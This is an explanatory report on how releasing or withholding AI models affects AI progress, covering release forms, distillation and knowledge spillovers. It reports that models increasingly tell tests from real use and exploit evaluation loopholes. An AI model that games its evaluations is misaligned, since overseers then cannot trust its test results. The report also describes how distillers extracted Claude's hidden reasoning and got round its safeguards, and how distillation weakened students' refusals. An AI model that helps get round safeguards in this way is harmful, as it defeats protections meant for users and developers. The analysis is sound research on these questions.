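# Releasing or restricting aligned AI models: the effect on the pace of AI progress

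## Forms of release, and what "AI progress" means

A company that trains a large AI model has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, share it with a few partners, sell access over the internet, or publish the model for anyone to copy. The choice affects safety, since a capable model can help people do harm. It may also affect how fast AI advances, because competitors can learn from a released model and customers can pay to use it. People who argue about this second effect often mean different things by "aligned", "release" and "progress", so these terms need to be defined first.

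### How developers build a model, and what "aligned" means

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer, and rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics where correctness is easy to check. They then build a product around the model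 and add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In the commercial sense, an aligned model is one that acts as its developer and users intend and refuses to help with serious harm. Some researchers also require that the model have no aims of its own that conflict with those of the people in charge, even when nobody is watching. Release decisions mostly depend on the commercial sense, in which alignment is a matter of degree. Developers judge it with imperfect tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a company may call its model aligned in good faith and be wrong.

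Protections added by post-training are in the weights and are released with them, though others can train them away. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights.

### The range of release

Writers on AI release now distinguish more levels than "open" and "closed". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six, from systems whose existence is secret to systems with every component public. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) lists seven. Five forms of release are enough to examine the effect on the pace of AI progress.

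| Form of release | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, unless the developer publishes a paper or a demonstration | There is nothing to take back |
| Selected partners | Outputs, and sometimes a copy of the weights under contract | Yes, if the model stays on the developer's servers; not reliably, if partners hold a copy |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Outputs, and with some services the option of a customised version that the developer runs | Yes, for future use; users keep the outputs they have saved |
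| Open weights | The weights, and so unlimited outputs and the freedom to modify the model | No |
| Open weights with data and code | The weights and most of the know-how for building them | No |

Know-how, meaning knowledge of how to build such a model, does not match the other columns neatly. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself and still publish a paper about it. Brammer gives papers their own level because a paper can prove that a capability is possible and can make replication much easier. Hosted access also reveals a little more than a model's outputs. OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models only through an interface for programmers, but Solaiman notes that outsiders worked out the models' sizes with a testing tool from the research collective EleutherAI.

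Hosting does let the developer keep control of a model. The developer provides the model's capabilities through an interface where it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. This is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits to Toby Shevlane. A recent example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, which is replaced on some requests by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, saw this on 2% of the tasks in one of its benchmarks, and Anthropic put the figure below 5% of sessions on average. According to the article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, programmers who reached Fable 5 through its interface got a refusal instead unless they switched the fallback on. One company can restrict different models to different degrees at the same time, as Anthropic did by not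 releasing another model, Claude Mythos 5, to the public.

Sharing weights with selected people is the least stable of the five arrangements. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and Brammer reports that the weights were circulating online a week after the company began taking requests. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing it, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to Solaiman.

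Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. Websites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep it and pass it on. Running the largest models, though, takes far more computing hardware than a household owns. Many people call models with public weights "open source", but these models usually don't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Foster (2025) quotes in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*. It requires freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Most developers who publish weights hold back the training data and much of the code, and some attach licence conditions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that people can adapt a model with the weights alone but cannot reproduce it from scratch. BLOOM, a multilingual model built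 by more than 1,000 researchers, is one of the few large models released with its data and code. A rival that wants to build its own model gains more from a release like that than from weights alone.

### Delay as a safety measure: GPT-2

Developers can also move along the range in steps. An early example is GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, having trained it in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It therefore published only the smallest version at first, with 124 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

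OpenAI spent the nine months studying how people used the smaller versions, while four research institutions examined the larger ones under special agreements. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later described the purpose as giving time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. Some of the findings influenced the decision to release the full model. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead.

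OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse. This is only weak evidence that the delay worked, because the same result would be expected if the model was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that the monitoring was limited because it relied on public forums, where states and sophisticated criminal groups do not plan.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some people who could have published a comparable model chose not to, including a student in Munich who changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done. By November, other developers had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI's delay controlled who had its own copy of the model but had much less effect on who could build a similar one, and for some months it depended on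 others choosing not to publish theirs.

The idea has lasted all the same. A technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed much the same sequence, from papers to hosted access to the weights.

### Three measures of progress

"AI progress" can refer to at least three quantities, and a release may move one of them without moving the others.

- The speed of the frontier is the rate at which the most capable models in existence improve, whether or not anyone outside the developer can use them.
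- The lag of followers is the time between a capability appearing at one laboratory and a comparable one appearing at another.
- Safety work relative to capability compares what developers can do to keep models safe with what the models can do.

Measuring the speed of the frontier, or a lag, requires a scale of capability that holds over several years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is not enough because, as Ho, Denain and colleagues point out, a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, and a good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. If several models have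 taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder. With enough of these overlaps, the method can place every model and benchmark on a single scale.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Let C be a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, and α the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply it separates models close to its own level. The model's expected score is then

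score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from benchmark results alone. The WeirdML and ARC-AGI benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a shallower slope, so a model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

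ECI scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale is linear, so a gain of ten points should be equally impressive at the bottom and at the top. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI puts the figure for models without that ability at 6 points a year. Small gaps between scores are less reliable, because the uncertainty interval around each score is about six points wide. For example, Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

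Epoch acknowledges other weaknesses in the index. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. A highly specialised model may also score low despite being excellent at its speciality.

The index has another serious limitation for questions about release, because it can rank only models with reported results. Independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly, and it does not appear among Epoch's record holders. If the leading companies held back all their best models for a year, the measured frontier would flatten, and outsiders could not tell from the index whether the actual frontier had flattened too.

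A follower's lag is the time since the leaders first reached its current level on the same scale. Epoch AI put open-weight models four months behind the closed frontier on average in early 2026, but the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

An invented example shows why the speed of the frontier and the lag need separate treatment. Suppose a leading laboratory stands at 150 on 1 January and a follower at 144. Each gains one point a month, as the leader has for years, so the follower is six months behind. The leader then releases its model, and by studying it the follower gains six points in the next three months instead of three. On 1 April the leader is at 153 and the follower is at 150, the level the leader had reached on 1 January. The lag has fallen from six months to three. The leader is still gaining one point a month,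 so the most capable model in the world is as good as it would have been without the release.

Safety work relative to capability is much harder to measure. Possible indicators include the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards and the time between a dangerous capability appearing and a tested defence against it. For example, OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, which it considered too low to rely on alone, and it found that the output of larger models was harder to detect. A safety tool that stays the same becomes less effective as models improve. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues find that developers have made safeguards more robust, but attackers still succeed at a high rate. This third measure can get worse in a year when safety research grows, if capability grows faster.

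Release can affect these quantities in several ways. Rivals can train on a released model's outputs, copy its weights or pick up know-how, and they may change their own plans in response. The developer can use both the current model and the revenue from it to build the next one. The form of release also determines who has to wait for access, which safety practices other developers see and might adopt, and what outside safety researchers can study.

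## How rivals train on a released model's outputs

Every kind of release lets some outsiders see what a model writes, and a rival can use that text to train a model of its own. In this process, called distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Most distillation is ordinary engineering. OpenAI, for example, distils its large models into the cheaper "mini" versions it sells alongside them. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission, and how much of their progress comes from doing so.

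### From answers to a new model

The original technique needed more than answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training reduces the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of

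p × log(p / q),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and Melbourne 2%. The student learns the right answer, and it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

Hosted access doesn't provide these numbers. The user gets finished text, in which the teacher has already picked one token at each step. For this reason, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through a hosted service. People now use the word to mean training on text that another model wrote, which can only teach the student to make that text more probable. With open weights, anyone who can run the model can calculate the full probabilities.

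A company that wants to distil a hosted model goes through roughly five steps.

1. It writes prompts aimed at a skill that it wants. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt looks like normal use, but a distiller sends tens of thousands of variations.
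2. It collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Leading companies now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so distillers look for ways to get it back. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.
3. It filters the answers. It can run code to see whether it works, compare mathematical results with known solutions, or ask a model to grade the rest.
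4. It trains the student on the answers that remain. This is supervised fine-tuning, the same process that developers use to teach a model from human-written examples.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning. The student attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

The last step, reinforcement learning, limits how much a rival can copy, because the student learns from the results of its own choices and so has to make the attempts itself. A stronger model's solution doesn't contain the student's typical mistakes, so the student can't learn from it how to recover from them. The stronger model can still write tasks and grade attempts, and Anthropic found DeepSeek using Claude as a grader. But Lambert notes that generating the attempts accounts for most of the computing cost, and the rival has to pay for that.

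### The scale of the campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access and spread the requests over many accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

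Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, attributes far more exchanges to Moonshot and DeepSeek than earlier counts did, and it adds other companies.

| Company | Exchanges in the February disclosure | Exchanges in the September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
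| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No new count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

According to Anthropic, some of this traffic came from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which secretly forwarded the customers' requests to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work, and kept copies for training. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation in September, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China's Ministry of Commerce called such accusations by American government agencies "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

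Exchanges are an awkward unit, because one may be a short question and another a long programming session. Lambert converts the February figures into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, which gives

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens,

or roughly 150 to 400 billion. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert considers a tenfold increase in such a set reasonable, so this much data could meaningfully improve a model.

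Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's share as negligible, but at the same rate it comes to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount needed to distil DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, at around 4 billion. A campaign as small as DeepSeek's first could therefore be useful if every exchange contained a good worked solution, though in some exchanges DeepSeek asked Claude only for grades or politically safe rewordings.

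### What the student gains

The best public example of distillation is DeepSeek's use of its own model, R1. When it released R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek also published smaller models, made by training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares them on three benchmarks: AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Model sizes are given in active parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token.

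| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of R1's skill. The smallest is only 13 points behind R1 on MATH, but it is 51 points behind on AIME and 38 on GPQA Diamond. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what a small student can learn.

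The same problem affects estimates of how much computing power distillation saves. The Qwen students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, but at least hundreds of times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. Epoch AI finds this difference suspicious and looks for evidence across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests that require extensive factual knowledge.

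Epoch AI guesses that training a model with a broad set of skills takes several times less compute with distillation, but probably not ten times less. Many trailing developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, so distillation would shrink their disadvantage but not remove it. The reduction in compute is larger for a company that wants only one narrow skill.

A rival's model learns considerably more from a released model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu 许, 2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's defences against such training, reports the company's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. A rival with access only to summaries can therefore still train a model that programs well.

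These savings mainly affect how far followers lag behind. A teacher model has to exist before anyone can distil it, so a rival that relies on distillation is usually catching up to a level that someone else has reached. A student model does occasionally outperform its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But Anthropic could use internal versions, while an outside rival can use only what Anthropic releases.

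### How much of the race distillation explains

Anthropic believes that the rapid progress of the companies it accused depends "in significant part" on American models. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to keep its lead, and Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese companies narrow that lead despite the controls. It says observers then mistake the copied capabilities for evidence that the controls have failed. It also worries that authoritarian governments will use distilled models for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance.

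In September 2026, the U.S. National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further, describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor. Outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. A particular teacher is also less valuable once other models have the same skill. Most importantly, the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, for which Chinese companies have built excellent systems of their own. Lambert doubts that anyone could easily say by how many months distillation narrows the gap between the United States and China.

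DeepSeek's research supports part of this view. The company trained one version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning. The process was less efficient and the model was somewhat erratic, but it learned to reason. Copied reasoning therefore gives a student model a head start but isn't essential. Rivals could also pay people to write worked examples. Western laboratories spend billions of dollars on mathematicians, programmers and other experts to write out how they solve problems, and China has plenty of such experts too.

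The newsletter Interconnected makes a similar argument after its author visited most of China's leading laboratories. It describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good data in China, which has no equivalent of the American companies that sell expert-written examples. It argues that such an industry would not be especially hard to build, so an end to distillation would be a temporary setback. It predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most, because those inside large technology companies have data from other parts of the business.

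Later evidence weakens some of these arguments. Alibaba, a large technology company with plenty of data, ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day. Lambert wrote in February, before Anthropic published counts more than ten times as high as the earlier ones. Companies are unlikely to go to this much trouble for something worthless. But while the volume of traffic shows how much they want the data, it is little evidence of how far behind they would be without it.

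Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower as a result.

Capability scores can't settle the question either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and then grew to about 9 by November. As SCSP acknowledges, these scores don't separate copied gains from the companies' own engineering. They do count against the strongest claims about distillation's effect, because the gap widened during 2025 even though the American agencies say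 the campaigns had begun by late 2024. Without distillation, however, it might have widened more.

The evidence best fits a moderate effect. Distillation probably shortens rivals' lag, especially in skills such as programming where the teacher model is well ahead. But a company with few chips and no reinforcement learning of its own could not stay close to the frontier by copying. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* and similarly calls distillation's role important but "not decisive".

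### Whether good conduct comes with the skill

Student models probably learn little of their teacher's conduct along with its skills, so training on an aligned model's outputs probably does little to spread alignment. A student can't inherit the developer's filters and account checks. It could learn the teacher's refusals, but a rival collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and has no reason to keep those it does see.

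Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with nearly every task. Anthropic also states that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the student.

Distillation can even damage safeguards that a student model already has. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), researchers took models that already refused harmful requests and used distillation to train them on harmless tasks. In several model families, the students got better at the tasks but also complied with harmful requests more often. The researchers used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of added weights. They expect full training to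 have the same effect, though perhaps to a different degree.

Training a student model on a teacher's safe answers doesn't reliably make the student safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make students more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers. The teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the jailbreak prompts, but training on its responses made the students less safe. The researchers suggest that the students magnified the teacher's small weaknesses.

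Other kinds of conduct show a mixed pattern. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students of a reasoning model with ordinary models that had been through instruction training:

- On harmless prompts, 20.3% of the students' answers were toxic, against 17.7% for the ordinary models.
- The students agreed with stereotypes more than twice as often, at 10.5% against 4.9%.
- They were better at protecting private information. In one attack, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, against 96.5%.

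A developer that deliberately copies safety can get better results. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless requests. They then distilled its safety behaviour into students that did not refuse harmless requests. This method requires access to the teacher's internals, so it suits a company working with its own model or with open weights. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that larger or more capable teachers don't always produce safer students.

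Traits may also pass through data that has nothing to do with them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model instructed to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers. Student models trained on those numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. In principle, good conduct could spread this way as well as bad. But Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, and a rival's student normally starts from a different one. The 2026 paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may not occur in ordinary full-scale training.

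A rival that distils an aligned model still has to do its own safety training, which it may do well, do badly or skip. In October 2026, Anthropic complained that companies had released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their capabilities. When that happens, rivals' safety work falls further behind their models' capabilities, even if the original developer has made no mistakes with its own model.

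### Making outputs harder to copy

Withholding a model is an effective defence against distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not offer to the public. Developers that want to keep selling a model have several weaker defences.

Ordinary safeguards against misuse can make it harder for rivals to train on a model's outputs. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

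Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. Claude now gives users a summary and a coded reference that lets it look up the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and then used the successful ones at scale.

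Anthropic responded with further restrictions, according to Xu. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation that precedes Claude's reasoning when using its newer models. Classifiers block attempts to extract that reasoning, repeat offenders get lower usage limits, and since 24 September customers have had to pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

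Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Determined rivals may still get enough. If the cut applied evenly, a campaign of Alibaba's size would still collect the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million exchanges. By Lambert's conversion, even the lower figure is at least 15 billion tokens, several times what Epoch AI thinks is necessary to distil R1. Rivals can also buy transcripts from resellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or move to a developer with weaker defences. Distillers are paying customers, so a developer that doesn't block them gains revenue. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens.

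These restrictions also affect ordinary users, who lose a detailed record of the model's reasoning that could help them check an answer. Researchers lose material to study. Lambert recalls that prominent early research on reasoning used the traces that Google's Gemini displayed before Google hid them. Some legitimate developers have had to update their software to work with Anthropic's new restrictions, and customers whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to EconoTimes. For a business that sends a million requests a day, that could still mean hundreds of refusals a day, and Anthropic may charge for them.

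## How know-how spreads when a model is withheld

A developer that keeps a model to itself stops rivals from distilling it, but they can still learn from its existence that a result is possible, and they often get some idea of how the developer achieved it. Their own researchers can then work out the rest. Economists call this movement of knowledge between companies a spillover, and it limits how much time a developer can gain by withholding a model.

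### What rivals can learn without access

When a laboratory announces a result, its rivals learn that the idea behind it works. A laboratory with ten promising ideas has to spread its people and chips across them, because most will probably fail. Once it knows that one has succeeded elsewhere, it can concentrate on that one. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time that other athletes soon matched once one runner had shown it was possible.

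Publications narrow the search further. Besides research papers, developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. System cards show which skills have improved and by how much, though they usually leave out how to build the model.

Researchers who change employers remember which experiments worked and which failed, and knowing the failures can save a rival months. Even news of a hire can hint at what a company is working on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes two public signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning models before it released one: a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning, and the hiring of the researcher Noam Brown.

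Know-how may also spread through informal talk, which is harder to trace. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement. If an outside research group heard that story, competitors probably hear technical gossip too.

### AlphaFold 2 and the first reasoning models

Epoch AI's clearest example of a model copied without access to it is AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It far outperformed its competitors in an international contest in late 2020. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold.

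The RoseTTAFold team knew the broad design of AlphaFold 2, including that it worked from sets of related protein sequences and that a single network handled the whole prediction. The team did not know the detailed architecture, the exact loss functions, or DeepMind's training techniques. DeepMind published these details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper came out.

On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing power to train. A few public hints were therefore enough for a small group to come close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months, though not to match it.

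Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of them, on 12 September 2024, and 130 days later DeepSeek published R1. R1 had reached o1-preview's level by then, according to the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Cloutier and colleagues used harder tests for the same period and found R1 still 12 points behind. An improved version of R1 caught up on those tests in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

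This is weaker evidence about withheld models than AlphaFold 2 is. OpenAI sold access to o1-preview from the start, so rivals could test it and collect its answers, even though it hid the full reasoning. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was also publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so rivals already knew something about the approach.

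### Why copied ideas don't make followers equal

Many followers have far less computing power than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The imbalance between countries is similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

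A new idea narrows the gap between leader and follower only if it helps the follower more. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and both adopt a method that doubles the value of each unit. They now have the equivalent of 200 and 20, which is still a ratio of ten to one. Some ideas help the larger company more. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more compute in bigger training runs.

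Knowledge also flows from followers to leaders. DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate different parts of a text. Any leader can use both. Researchers also move in both directions, but the leaders can pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

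A follower that understands a new method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI considers three months a plausible length for the training run, and the leaders keep improving during that time. The follower usually has to run experiments first, because public information rarely covers every detail. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so borrowing ideas has not saved them most of the cost of research.

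Economists have tried to measure spillovers in other industries. One estimate, cited by Epoch AI, is that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for the quality of an AI model, but the figure suggests that spillovers help a company without replacing its own research.

Epoch AI concludes that copying ideas is probably not enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Reasoning models are a partial exception. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, although Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. After a major discovery, a follower can gain a lot from a method that takes little compute to apply. Even if copying ideas can't make a follower equal to the leader, it can affect whether the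 follower is four months or a year behind.

### How far behind the followers are

The best measurements of this lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. This only roughly compares followers with leaders, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies with much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight score on its capabilities index with the best score of any model, using data since January 2023. It measured the lag as the time open-weight models took to match the leading score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not statistically distinguishable from the leader's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as having caught up, about 14 months after GPT-4.

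For its May 2026 update, Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May. For the best open-weight model available each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under this generous rule, the lag is four months. It grows to six if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

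Other measurements cover particular skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of Epoch AI's method to hacking ability. Its index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly tests whether a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), combines 70 short hacking tasks with attacks on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

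The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on five subjects, partly with unpublished benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

| Published | Measured by | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3) |
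| May 2026 | CAISI | General, one model | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

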